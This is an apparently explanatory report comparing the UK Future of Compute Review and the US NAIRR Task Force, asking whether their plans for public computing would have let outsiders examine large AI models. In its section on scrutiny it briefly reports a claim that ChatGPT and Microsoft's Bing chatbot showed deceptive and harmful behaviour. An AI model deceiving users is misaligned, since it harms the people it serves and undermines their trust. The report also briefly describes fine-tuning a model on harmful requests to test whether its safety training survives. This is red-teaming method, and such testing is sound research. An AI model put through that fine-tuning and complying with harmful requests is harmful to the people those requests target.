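# The UK and US compute reviews of 2021 to 2023 and public capacity to study large AI models

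## What were the two reviews, and what does studying a large model require?

Between 2021 and 2023, the US and UK governments each asked a panel of experts what computing power their researchers needed. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource Task Force designed a shared national facility for AI research, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In the United Kingdom, the Independent Review of the Future of Compute covered large-scale computing from weather models to cloud services, with AI as one use among several. Meanwhile, a gap that specialists call the compute divide was widening between the computing power a few large companies could put into a single AI model and what universities and public bodies could.

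A government that spends public money on the compute divide may want to help its scientists make discoveries and its start-ups grow. It may also want people outside the AI companies to be able to examine the largest models and check the companies' claims about them. What the two panels wrote partly shows whether they had such examination in mind. Whether their machines would have made it possible is a technical question that depends on what a researcher needs to study a large model.

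### The two panels

Congress acted first, using the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to direct the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, to set up a task force in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The task force began on 10 June 2021 with twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The White House said in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) that the task force would write a road map for wider access to research tools, and would submit an interim report to Congress in May 2022 and a final one that November.

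The NAIRR Task Force (2022) published its interim report on time, on 25 May 2022, after holding seven public meetings and considering 84 responses to a public call for views. Lynne Parker, the White House official who co-chaired the task force, described the problem as a growing "resource divide" in which only large technology companies and rich universities could easily get the computing power and data needed for frontier work.

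Nineteen days later Rishi Sunak, then the UK's finance minister, launched the British review. The UK Government's announcement, *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week*, listed three goals: to understand the country's computing needs over the next decade, to find cost-effective ways of giving researchers and industry internationally competitive access, and to establish how computing would help make the UK a "Science Superpower". Examining AI models was not one of these goals, although a panel's recommendations do not always follow its terms of reference.

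Zoubin Ghahramani chaired the five-member British panel while he was both a professor at Cambridge and a vice-president at Google. The American task force also included a Google vice-president, Andrew Moore of the company's cloud business. Both men had obvious expertise, and their jobs at Google are not evidence of bias, but they are relevant when considering whether public bodies should examine the models of companies like Google.

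OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the last two meetings of the US NAIRR Task Force. The meeting list in the task force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), shows that members deliberated on the report on 21 October and met on 13 January 2023 only to vote on it. The White House released the report on 24 January. The members had presumably settled most of the plan before the public reaction to ChatGPT began.

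The British panel published its findings on 6 March 2023, a few weeks after the American panel, in the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), which named ChatGPT among its examples of rapid progress. OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model, eight days later, so neither panel could take it into account.

### Compute, training and weights

"Compute" has no standard definition. The UK panel used the word for systems that combine processors, memory, storage and networking on a larger scale than everyday computers. The combination matters because chips working on one large model must constantly exchange intermediate results. The panel described a chemistry project by Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind that had to run on a German supercomputer. No public machine in Britain was large enough, and commercial cloud services cost too much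 and their links between chips were too slow.

Most of the arithmetic in AI runs on accelerators, specialised chips that do a narrow range of calculations much faster than a general-purpose processor. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. NVIDIA's A100 was the usual standard of comparison when the two panels were working.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is roughly one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Engineers use the term both for a machine's speed, in operations per second, and for the total number of operations in a job, and the two are easy to confuse. A good smartphone performs about 10^12 operations per second, and an "exascale" supercomputer performs at least 10^18. The UK panel used the term for a total when it put the largest commercial training runs at "millions of exaflops".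 One million exaflops is 10^24 operations, which would take a machine sustaining 10^18 operations per second about twelve days.

Speeds also depend on how precise the arithmetic is. AI work tolerates less precision than physics does, and the same chips run faster at lower precision. The British review lists Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, at 175 petaflops (0.175 exaflops) in the standard ranking and at 10 exaflops of "AI performance", more than fifty times as fast.

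An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training sets their values. The computer takes a passage of text, uses the current weights to predict the next word or part of a word, compares the prediction with what actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Running the finished model, called inference, involves only the prediction step and leaves the weights unchanged. A single answer therefore takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, though a company with millions of users still needs a great many accelerators to serve them.

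Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings without anyone's permission. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-4 or the models behind ChatGPT. Outsiders could use these models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

### Four ways to study a large model

The most demanding way to study a large model is to train a comparable one from scratch. This gives researchers full control, so they can remove a class of documents from the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes, but each such comparison requires another training run. The NAIRR Task Force collected published estimates of about $50,000 for training a language model with 110 million parameters and $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. The larger model was about 14 times the size and cost 32 times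 as much. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Publicly funded researchers have nonetheless trained large models. A French-led effort used 384 A100s on a national supercomputer for four months to train BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. The UK panel found fewer than 1,000 A100s available to all British researchers, while Meta used 21,400 in 2022. Accelerators are the main constraint, but a team also needs data, skilled engineers and some idea of what it is trying to match, and OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4. Experiments on BLOOM cannot establish how GPT-4 behaves, though they may suggest what to look for.

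Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on a small set of chosen examples. A researcher might use a few thousand harmful requests paired with compliant answers to test whether the developer's safety training survives, or a set of specialist problems to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. The computing normally costs much less than the original training did, particularly with methods that adjust only a fraction of the weights. But the researcher needs either a copy of the weights or a service through which the developer does the fine-tuning on request. With a service, the developer decides which models to offer and which examples to accept.

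Other researchers inspect a model's internals. They record the intermediate numbers computed on the way to an answer and look for patterns, such as one that appears whenever the answer is false. They can then suppress the pattern and see whether the answers change. They need the weights, or at least a platform that runs their own code on them, because an API that returns only text doesn't give access to those numbers. This work takes much less hardware than training. At two bytes per weight, a model of BLOOM's size takes up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on five 80-gigabyte A100s, although in practice a researcher would probably use a server with eight. Large studies need more hardware, mostly to finish sooner.

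The cheapest way to study a large model is to query it through an interface. The researcher sends in questions, records the answers, and counts errors, dangerous instructions, and differences in how the model treats different groups. The model runs on the developer's machines, so the researcher may need only a laptop and a budget for fees. But the developer controls the conditions. It can cap the number of queries, filter the answers, forbid certain tests in its terms of service, or replace the model halfway through a study. Even without these restrictions, a researcher can hardly show by querying that a model never does something harmful, only that it sometimes does.

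When a developer keeps a model's weights private, more public hardware mainly helps people who want to train a comparable model. It would have done little for an academic in 2023 who wanted to fine-tune or inspect GPT-4. Two British policy organisations made a similar point about the UK review. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended that the AI Research Resource, the facility for AI researchers that the panel had proposed, offer API access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) as well as compute. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, likewise suggested helping academics get access to existing large models.

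Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the obstacle to studying it is hardware rather than access. Any university department could download BLOOM, but a department without accelerators could do very little with it. Public compute therefore lets more researchers fine-tune and inspect open models. How much this helps them understand the leading closed models depends on how similar the open and closed models are.

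Developers also have options between publishing the weights and offering a text box. Under structured access, outsiders use a model through an interface or secure platform while the developer keeps the weights. A narrow version permits only queries, but a broader one could let approved researchers fine-tune the model or record the numbers it computes internally. That would make up for much of the access researchers lose when the weights are private.

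### Scrutiny and research infrastructure

Scrutiny of a model means that people independent of its developer examine what it can do, how it fails and whether claims about it are true. One argument for scrutiny is that the results of training are hard to predict. GovAI (2023) and several co-signatories argued that the most advanced systems tend to have unpredictable abilities, and cited ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot as recent systems that had shown deceptive and harmful behaviour.

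Research infrastructure is a shared facility that serves whatever projects researchers propose. Its managers have to keep it running and divide time on it fairly, but they have no duty to examine any particular system.

The difference lies much more in the rules than in the hardware, as British supercomputing shows. The Met Office, the national weather service, has to produce daily forecasts. It owns a large machine for weather and climate work and gives outsiders little or no access to it. ARCHER2, the most powerful public research system in the country at the time, also runs climate models but has no forecasts to produce. It takes applications from academics, and the UK panel observed that the usual procedure for such national machines favours excellent science over "mission-led activity".

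A cluster of accelerators is just as flexible. Researchers can use it to design a drug one day and to test whether a chatbot gives useful help with a cyberattack the next. When the UK Government later announced two new supercomputers for AI research, it promised both safety tests on advanced AI models and breakthroughs in drug discovery and clean energy.

The number and type of chips a panel recommended are therefore weak evidence of what it wanted them for. A general research facility may also produce scrutiny that nobody planned, because some users propose it. The NAIRR Task Force expected something like this, and listed AI auditing, testing and safety among the many fields that wider access would help. But a researcher who must compete for machine time and has no agreement with a company is in a weak position to examine a model the company would prefer to keep closed. Nobody has to respond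 to the results when they appear in a journal, either.

### Five questions for each report

Five questions help to tell the two purposes apart in what the panels wrote:

1. What purpose did the panel state? Safety or auditing in a list of promising research topics counts for less than a goal with money and staff behind it.
2. Who may use the machines? Academics, companies and government evaluators have different reasons to examine a model, and a regulator without an account cannot run tests.
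3. How large are the machines? The size decides whether users can train something comparable to a company's model or only run and adjust models that others have trained.
4. Do users get access to companies' models? Without it, even a very large machine leaves them to study open models and models of their own.
5. Must anyone act on what users find? A finding may oblige a company to fix a fault or a regulator to open an inquiry, or it may oblige nobody to do anything.

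## What did the UK review want public compute for?

The British panel wanted public compute mainly to help researchers make discoveries and businesses grow. Its report also contains several sentences on oversight, safety and access to companies' models. How much these sentences matter depends on whose conduct they concern and whether the panel turned them into recommendations.

### The remit and the panel

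The review's terms of reference, quoted at the launch by the technology news site The Stack, were broader than its three official goals. Ministers wanted the panel to treat compute as a strategic resource for the entire economy rather than "simply a system for research". They also asked whether the government had any reason to intervene in the market for compute and, if so, whether it should provide machines itself or act in some other way. The panel could have proposed rules for the companies that use the most compute, or a public laboratory to test what they build, under these terms, but ministers did not ask for either.

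The call for evidence closed on 5 August 2022. The Stack's *HMG wants your views on the "future of compute"* lists its twelve questions, most of them about demand, supply, access and procurement. One was about the risks of the growing use of compute and how best to reduce them, and several people who worried about large AI models used it to give their views. None of the twelve questions was about who should examine the models or what machines they should use to do it.

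Four weeks after the call closed, ministers named the four people who would join Ghahramani. The UK government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review* gives their backgrounds. Anne Trefethen was a professor of scientific computing at Oxford. Graham Spittle, dean of innovation at Edinburgh, had been IBM's chief technology officer in Europe. Shaheen Sayed led the technology business of the consultancy Accenture in the UK and Ireland, and Sue Daley was a director of techUK, the technology trade association. Damian Collins, a minister in the digital department, told Parliament in a written answer, *Future of Compute Review* (2022), that the government wanted broad expertise in the applications of compute, including simulation and modelling, from different parts of industry and research. The members would check the quality of the evidence, and neither they nor the chair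 would be paid.

None of the five held a post at a regulator or at an organisation that tests AI systems, but some had related experience. Daley's work at techUK included digital ethics, and Ghahramani had been founding deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies how AI affects society.

The panel built on two earlier reports. The first, the UK government's *Large-scale computing* (2021), covered supercomputers in general and argued for better national coordination. It was published by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, and counted twelve British systems among the 500 fastest publicly listed machines in the world. An accompanying announcement, the UK government's *Coordinating the UK’s large-scale computing ecosystem*, presented supercomputers as tools for solving "industrial and scientific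 problems". The report made seven recommendations, and techUK's *New Government Office for Science review* lists first the one for a team inside government to lead policy. Scully (2023), in *ICT*, another written answer from a minister, confirms that the government launched the compute review in response to the report.

The second report was about AI. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the consultancy Technopolis wrote it for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. According to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Survey* (2022), a notice inviting researchers to take part, the project covered the computing, data and skills needed to develop and use AI. The report's main finding, as summarised by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that Britain would not become an "AI superpower" without substantial investment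 in this infrastructure. The panel cited it as a 2022 report, but Technopolis' *Review of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* (2023) is dated 6 April 2023, a month after the panel's own report. The panel presumably used an earlier version.

Like both studies, the panel started with the work that researchers and businesses wanted to do, then considered what equipment they lacked.

### The ten recommendations

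The panel grouped its recommendations under three aims. The first three recommendations are meant to unlock growth, the next four to build machines, and the last three to support the people who use them.

| | Recommendation | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a long-term direction | A ten-year vision in 2023, a detailed roadmap by spring 2024, and early planning for later generations of machines |
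| 2 | Coordinate public compute | A national body to carry out the vision, guide users and collect data |
| 3 | Widen the use of compute | Hardware, software, skills and data for all users, with help for newcomers such as small businesses |
| 4 | Build towards exascale | At least 250 petaflops immediately and at least one exaflop by 2026, with more software engineers |
| 5 | Improve access through the cloud | A trial of moving work between systems, joint purchasing, and clearer accounting advice |
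| 6 | Increase compute for AI research | An AI Research Resource by summer 2023, and accelerators in future public machines |
| 7 | Limit environmental damage | Planning guidance, greener procurement, and training in efficient use |
| 8 | Attract and keep skilled people | Digital education, training tied to new machines, and international staff exchanges |
| 9 | Make systems secure | Design principles and guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre |
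| 10 | Work with other countries | Continued access to foreign machines, joint purchasing, and shared projects |

None of the ten mentions AI safety, examining AI models or regulating AI companies. In his covering letter, Ghahramani picked out national coordination, the path to exascale and more capacity for AI research as priorities.

The last of these is Recommendation 6, which has two parts. The panel first asked the government to establish the AI Research Resource (AIRR) by summer 2023, a few months after the report was published. It would have at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators for immediate use by "academic and commercial users within the AI community". The panel thought this would be enough for every AI researcher in the country to run exploratory experiments, and for large training runs too. Users would also get important datasets and help from skilled staff.

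The second part covered later machines. The panel wanted the government to treat AI as a "first-class use case", meaning designers should plan for it from the start instead of fitting it around the needs of physicists and climate scientists. It asked for accelerators at every level, from the national exascale machine to regional centres and individual universities, and suggested that the regional centres try a variety of chips.

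The figure of 3,000 was the panel's judgement, based on what British academics already had, what other countries were spending, how fast the research community was growing, and what a large training run needed. The panel called it an immediate need and expected it to rise. Because a new machine would take time to buy and build, the panel suggested renting commercial cloud services in the meantime. It also raised the possibility of a partnership with industry, which might save public money and bring in outside expertise. It did not discuss what such a partnership would mean for a researcher who wanted to examine a model made by the partner.

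### Growth, talent and competition

The panel based its economic argument partly on forecasts for earlier British supercomputers. It cited expected benefits of 6.5 to 19.5 times the cost for a set of research machines, 9 times for the Met Office's weather machine, and 12.1 times for Cambridge-1, which the chip company NVIDIA built for health research. The Cambridge-1 figure is hard to reconcile with the panel's own figures of $100 million invested and about $825 million in benefits, which give a ratio of a little over 8. None of the forecasts was for a general AI facility like the AIRR.

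For AI itself, the panel relied on a 2022 paper by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson on the economic effects of using AI in research and development. The panel took from it the claim that AI could double the rate of productivity growth compared with the average of the previous 75 years. The panel did not try to estimate the value of knowing more about how AI models behave, which would have been much harder to express as a ratio. A finance minister reading the report would have found a figure for growth but no comparable figure for scrutiny.

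The panel also worried that universities were losing staff. Researchers reported that the shortage of accelerators made it particularly hard for British universities to hire and keep AI specialists. Some specialists were moving to companies or abroad, although the panel called its evidence for this anecdotal. It found that software engineers were leaving universities for other reasons too, including low salaries and short contracts, which new machines would not fix.

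Competition with other countries is a theme throughout the report. Britain had been level with Japan in total supercomputing performance in 2005, but by November 2022 it ranked tenth in the world, with 1.3% of global capacity. Canada was paying for hundreds of advanced GPUs at each of its three national AI institutes, and France had added accelerators to a national supercomputer, while Britain had no public machine dedicated to AI. The government had already said in its National AI Strategy that it intended to make the country a "global AI superpower", and the panel gave that ambition as a reason for the AIRR in Recommendation 6.

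The panel gave the example of a team at University College London and King's College London that was training models on large collections of brain scans so that doctors could recognise signs of disease more precisely. Public machines could not support the work, so the team bought small clusters of its own and used Cambridge-1 free of charge. The panel listed autonomous vehicles, and health and medicine, as typical applications of AI computing.

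### What the panel wrote about oversight

The passages on scrutiny in the report published by the UK Government are in the chapters on demand and infrastructure. The first is about academic AI researchers. They had so little public compute that some worked through partnerships with companies or foreign institutions and lost part of their independence. The panel added that this had "implications for oversight and safety".

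The panel did not say what the implications were. An academic who depends on a company's machines might hesitate to publish an unflattering study of its model. Companies might also lend their machines for work that could lead to products but not for safety research. The panel may have been thinking of the second problem, since it mentioned research with less direct routes to commercialisation in the same sentence. The passage is about the position of academics and only indirectly about how companies behave, and in the next sentence the panel returned to spin-outs and start-ups. The AIRR would have reduced the dependence by giving academics other machines to use, but the panel did not mention independence, oversight or safety when it recommended the facility.

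A few lines later the panel wrote that AI researchers need to "interrogate the underlying data" to understand how it affects the behaviour of a trained model. If a model gives worse medical advice about women than about men, for example, researchers with the training data can check whether the texts it learned from had the same fault. But the panel was discussing large open datasets, which independent researchers often assemble with private donations. It did not propose that companies reveal what they had used to train their own models. The recommendations partly took up the idea by saying the AIRR should provide "a wide range of key datasets", but a dataset supplied for a researcher's own project does not show what went into somebody else's model. The panel had also placed data policy outside its remit.

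The passage on national power is more ambitious. The panel warned that inadequate compute left Britain without "the agency to steer the development of frontier AI" according to its own values and objectives. Steering here means influencing the foreign companies and governments at the front of the field. Britain could do this by examining their models, particularly if a government could act on the results. It could also build competing models or have researchers whose ideas other people adopt. The panel then called for investment in compute for "AI tools and research", which suggests that it mostly meant taking part in the development of frontier AI. In Recommendation 6, the panel turned the warning into a request to keep Britain internationally competitive and did not mention steering.

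In one sentence that deals directly with access to companies' models, the panel wrote that public systems should be able to host large models for many users, and should offer a platform where companies could securely share private models with "select users" through structured access. This proposal would have done more for scrutiny than anything else in the report, because approved researchers might have been able to fine-tune and inspect closed models on a public machine.

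British research already had controlled access of this kind. Elsewhere in the report, the panel described Trusted Research Environments, secure computers where approved researchers work with sensitive data such as patient records. The managers check the researcher and the project, and they check the results before anything leaves. The panel did not suggest this method for AI models, though it would have been a natural starting point.

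It also did not say who would select the platform's users, whether they could test a model for dangerous abilities, or why a company would agree to take part. A company might well let academics use a model to analyse proteins but forbid them to study the model itself. In its submission to the review, GovAI had recommended structured access to prevent misuse while still allowing safe use, which is a different aim from checking up on developers. The panel used "should" in its sentence about the platform, as it did in its firm proposals, but it left the platform out of Recommendation 6 and the boxed list of actions that ends the discussion of AI compute.

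The longest passage on oversight is a paragraph near the end of the same discussion that makes three suggestions. The first is that the government "may wish to consider" how AI research undergoes ethics and safety oversight. AI research is increasingly dual-use, meaning that the same results can be used for good or harm. Such oversight would cover how researchers conduct their work, including those using the new public machines, much as a university ethics committee reviews a medical trial. It would not have let anyone examine a company's model.

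The panel then suggested that investment in compute could support two existing government programmes. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had published a roadmap for AI assurance, which covers audits, tests and certificates that give people reason to trust an AI system. The Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy, was preparing an approach to regulation. Both programmes concerned how organisations develop or use AI, so this suggestion comes closer to scrutiny of companies. Public compute could have given auditors somewhere to run tests, but the panel did not say that auditors should have time on the AIRR, or how else the investment would help.

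The panel gave the example of research into technical ways of monitoring and verifying the compute used to train and run advanced AI systems. A very large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks, so a reliable record of how the chips were used could help confirm what a company or other developer reported about it. The record would show roughly how much computation went into a model and perhaps when it was trained, but someone would still have to test the model to find out what it could do. The panel proposed public support for this research but did not propose that anyone monitor a company.

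The panel worded all three suggestions tentatively, writing that the government "may wish" to act on one and "could" act on the others. On accelerators, it wrote that the government "must" invest and "should" establish the AIRR. None of the three suggestions appears among the recommendations.

Recommendation 2 called for the new coordinating body to "measure and monitor UK compute". As the preceding chapter shows, this meant collecting statistics on supply and demand, though the phrase could easily be read as a proposal to track large training runs. Officials had poor information because cloud companies did not publish usage figures and public facilities did not routinely keep records of unsuccessful applications. The panel proposed choosing some standard measures and surveying users regularly. Better statistics would have helped the government decide where to put the next machine, but not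 find out what any company was training.

### Public bodies as users

The panel treated the public sector as one of three groups of compute users, alongside universities and businesses. Its account of how public bodies use computers would be an obvious place to mention government examination of AI models, if the panel had expected any.

The largest user the review described was the Met Office. The Ministry of Defence's uses of compute included cryptography, combat simulation and missile defence, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment simulated the use and storage of nuclear weapons. The environment department analysed flood defences, food supply and whether farmers complied with the rules. NHS Digital, then the health service's technology agency, used compute to support doctors and patients.

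The list includes no AI regulator or evaluator of AI models. The panel also did not mention any existing regulators that might have wanted to test AI products, such as those responsible for medicines, personal data or financial services. The environment department's checks on farmers show that computers can help government regulate an industry, but those checks do not involve regulating AI.

Several public bodies in the report were building or trying out AI tools. The environment department had trained models to find old drainage channels in images of peatland, so that teams could block them and keep carbon in the soil. NHS projects had produced tools to predict which patients would miss appointments and to assess the needs of frail patients. Another possible project would judge the seriousness of mould in people's homes from photographs. Errors in some of these tools could harm people, for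 instance by giving low priority to a patient who needed help. The panel presented the tools as examples of what compute could do for public services and did not ask who would check them.

The panel's closest example to an evaluator is ORCHA, a small company that assesses health apps so that doctors can decide which to prescribe. It worked with data scientists at a public computing centre to automate part of its reviews. The project shows that public facilities could help an independent assessor examine more products than its staff could alone. But the chapter includes ORCHA as an example of a small business that public support had helped to expand, and the company was assessing phone apps rather than large AI models.

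The panel said it had difficulty gathering evidence about compute in the public sector, so its list may have missed some users. Britain also had no public body dedicated to testing frontier models when the report came out, which made it hard for the panel to describe what such a body would need. It could still have recommended creating one, or asked existing regulators how they would use better computers. The twenty people it thanked by name include directors of supercomputing centres, scientists, and executives from computer manufacturers and Amazon's cloud business, but no one who worked for a regulator.

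### The Turing Foundation Model

The panel included one plan to put the public sector at the frontier of AI. The Alan Turing Institute wanted to build large language models with partners in government and industry, under the name Turing Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many tasks.

The institute was concerned that only a few companies, most of them foreign, could afford to develop such models. It described its own as a "sovereign" resource that public bodies could trust. The project would also train hundreds of PhD students and lead to new companies from the outset.

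This was a proposal to build a model, and a public body with its own model would have less need to examine anyone else's. A hospital worried about how an American company had trained its chatbot could use the Turing model instead, if the Turing model was good enough. That would protect the public bodies that switched, but not the millions of people who kept using the commercial product.

Building a model helps indirectly with scrutiny. People who have trained a large model know what data went into it, what went wrong and which shortcuts are tempting, so they would be better at judging a company's account of its own work. Outsiders could also examine a public model if the institute allowed it. Government would have gained people with skills otherwise concentrated in a few companies, and some of them might have gone on to test those companies' models.

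The panel mentioned none of this. It presented the project as a case study in the section on AI compute and did not recommend that the government pay for it, although a machine that could support large training runs would have made a similar project possible.

### Two ways to read the review

The panel told ministers that compute would produce growth, scientific discoveries and international standing. In its own summary, the UK Government likewise described the recommendations as a way to "spur growth" and secure the country's status as a science and technology superpower.

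The review was less consistent about who could use the AIRR. Recommendation 6 names academic and commercial users, but in the earlier chapter the panel proposed two routes to access. Any AI researcher in the country could have individual access for small experiments, while larger projects would apply through frequent competitions open to "any UK entity". That wording would have let a regulator apply for time to test a model. However, the regulator would have competed with scientists and start-ups in a process meant to "spark innovation", and it might have waited months for a decision on its application while the model was already in use.

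The panel wanted the AIRR to support training runs larger than the one that produced BLOOM, so it would have had ample compute to inspect or fine-tune an open model of BLOOM's size. Access to companies' closed models depended on the platform for structured access, which the panel left out of its recommendations.

Nobody would have had to act on what users found. The coordinating body was to advise the government on investment in compute and had no role in relation to AI developers. The nearest thing to a duty was a common condition of using public machines, that users publish their results. This condition helps scrutiny because a company cannot easily suppress a published finding. The panel, however, raised it as an obstacle for businesses that wanted to protect their intellectual property.

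One can still reasonably argue that the panel meant public compute to support scrutiny. The panel raised oversight even though ministers had not asked about it. It saw that academics who relied on companies had lost some independence, proposed a way for companies to share private models, and connected spending on compute with AI assurance and regulation. It also criticised a system in which each facility chose its own projects and nobody made sure that the results served national priorities. A government that counted AI safety among those priorities could have used the coordinating body and the AIRR to pursue it without contradicting the report. On this view, the panel proposed the machines and the general idea, and sensibly left the details to those writing the government's policy on regulation.

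The argument that the review wanted public compute for research and growth is stronger. The panel specified the number of accelerators, the season in which they should arrive and who should use them, but gave no number, date or responsible body for oversight. It also told ministers that all ten of its recommendations were important and that a piecemeal approach was unlikely to work, which gave them little reason to look for further proposals in the middle of chapter 4.

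Journalists read the report the same way. Computer Weekly's *Government Future of Compute Review calls for nationally coordinated IT infrastructure strategy* described a plan to help Britain become a technology superpower, and Research Professional News' *Improving compute must align with major R&D strategies* emphasised cheaper and faster research. AI governance specialists, in a response published by GovAI, said the review lacked adequate strategies for responsible and well-governed use of compute.

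The panel saw scrutiny as a possible benefit of public compute but did not ask the government to provide for it. Recommendation 6 already included datasets and skilled staff in what the AIRR should offer, and the panel could easily have added the platform for private models, with regulators and independent evaluators among its users.

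## What did the US task force want public compute for?

The American task force wanted public compute mainly so that more people could do AI research. It also wrote that wider access would help with auditing, testing and AI safety. Its plan opened the machines to advocacy groups and federal agencies, which the British panel had not named as users of the AIRR. Most of the oversight in the plan applied to people using the public machines, and very little applied to companies that trained large models on their own machines.

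### The charge from Congress

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked the task force whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and how the government should establish and sustain one. The Act defined the NAIRR as a system that would give researchers and students in all scientific fields access to compute, datasets, educational tools and technical help. Under this definition, auditors and regulators could use it only if they counted as researchers.

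Congress also specified nine elements of the plan, which the NAIRR Task Force reprinted in its final report. They were goals and measures of success, ownership, governance, technical capabilities, access to government data, security, privacy and civil rights, long-term funding, and the roles of agencies. The element on privacy and civil rights comes closest to oversight of AI, but Congress limited it to the NAIRR and the research done there, so it covered a university team that trained a model on the public machines but not a company that trained one in its own data centre.

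The same Act created a broader National AI Initiative. One of its four objectives was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI in both the public and private sectors. The task force could have cited this objective to support a proposal for independent tests of companies' models, although Congress had not asked it for one.

### The members and the experts they heard

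The university members included Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), and Dan Stanzione, who ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The private members included Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Daniela Braga, founder of Defined.ai. The government members came from the White House, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a national laboratory, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

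The NIST member was Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of its Information Technology Laboratory. NIST was then writing its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance to help developers consider trustworthiness when they design, use and evaluate AI products. Nobody on the British panel held a comparable post. Tabassi gave the task force access to expertise in assessing AI systems, but she was only one of its twelve members. The task force asked whoever ran the NAIRR to consider the framework when writing the facility's policies, but it did not suggest that NIST use the NAIRR to test companies' products.

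The task force heard from outside experts at most of its eleven public meetings. A session in December 2021 covered privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Judging by its title, an April 2022 session called "Building responsible AI review processes for the NAIRR" was about how to review research done on the public machines. Other sessions covered data, user support, governance models and similar projects abroad. Independent testing of companies' models was not a listed topic, though some speakers may well have raised it.

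### From aims to a plan

In its interim report of May 2022, the NAIRR Task Force set out what the NAIRR should achieve and left the details of building it for later. Its central recommendation was to "strengthen and democratize the U.S. AI innovation ecosystem" while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022), a White House post published the same day, repeated the aim of strengthening and democratising research.

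The task force divided this aim into four goals, which it kept in the final report:

- **Innovation:** support the development of new AI methods and help to bring them into use.
- **Diversity of talent:** lower the barriers to AI research for people of all backgrounds, at all kinds of institutions, throughout the country.
- **Capacity:** enable a growing number of American researchers to work with the most advanced tools.
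- **Trustworthy AI:** offer information, tools and training for research that encourages people to develop and adopt trustworthy, responsible AI.

The last goal is the most relevant to scrutiny. Research toward it could include tests that show a system is untrustworthy, since developers need to find faults before they can fix them. But the task force mainly described help for people who wanted to build better systems.

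Concern about harm was another reason the task force wanted AI researchers to be more diverse. Among US residents who received AI doctorates in 2020, about 7% were Hispanic and 2% were Black, and women earned about a fifth of AI doctorates in North America. The task force argued that this lack of diversity contributed to biased AI tools, and that a wider range of researchers would help make systems "inclusive by design". The argument is plausible, but the remedy is slow because students have to learn the field and find jobs before they can influence what companies build. It would not help someone who needed to know how an existing model treated Black job applicants.

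In a Federal Register notice (2022), the White House and the NSF asked for public comments on the interim report, particularly on how the government might put its recommendations into practice. The notice said that the final report should appear in December. The final report lists only 24 written replies, including ones from GovAI and the AI company Anthropic. Officials had scheduled two hours for a public listening session in June, but only eight people spoke and it ended after about 55 minutes.

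In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force chose the NSF to house the NAIRR, although only by majority opinion. It replaced the proposed board of governors with a committee of federal agencies because members feared that two supervising bodies would give conflicting instructions. It also added a budget, a timetable, a draft law, and the option of a small pilot while the full system was being built.

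The final report contains more about risk. Its executive summary acknowledges concerns that AI could have negative social and environmental consequences, and its introduction mentions growing concern about misuse. The report also adds a paragraph on trustworthiness as one of four areas where the country could strengthen AI research.

In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force proposed that the NAIRR "specifically" allocate resources to research on AI trustworthiness. A researcher trying to find out why chatbots gave dangerous advice would then have had some protection from competing with physicists for the same machines. The final report, however, reserves no machine time for this research, and the task force did not explain why. Perhaps the members thought that a general goal would be enough, or that each agency should set its own priorities.

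In its final plan, the task force asked the NAIRR's operator to record and report the percentage of machine time used for environmental research. It made no equivalent request for research on safety or auditing, so officials might not have known how much of that research the NAIRR supported.

### How the NAIRR would have worked

The task force proposed a federated system rather than a single national computer. Federal agencies would pay universities, national laboratories and cloud companies to provide computing time, datasets and other services, and researchers would reach them all through one website with a single login. The task force wanted the system to have at least 18 providers once the NAIRR was fully running.

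Several bodies would share control. A steering committee of senior officials from different agencies would set the direction and choose the providers. An office at the NSF, with eight to ten federal staff, would supervise an independent, non-governmental organisation called the Operating Entity, which would run the website, train users and manage most applications. Boards on science, technology and ethics and a committee of users would advise the Operating Entity.

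The system would start with two zones, NAIRR-Open for ordinary research and teaching, and NAIRR-Secure for sensitive material such as health records and confidential government statistics. NAIRR-Secure would have rules like those of Britain's Trusted Research Environments. The NAIRR Task Force designed it for datasets and, like the British panel, did not suggest using such an environment for companies' private models.

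The task force estimated that the NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years: $2.25 billion for the resource providers, about $370 million for the Operating Entity, and $30 million for outside evaluators to check whether the NAIRR itself was working well. Every two years the agencies would commit $750 million to a new group of providers, each operating for six years, so that the equipment would not all become obsolete at once.

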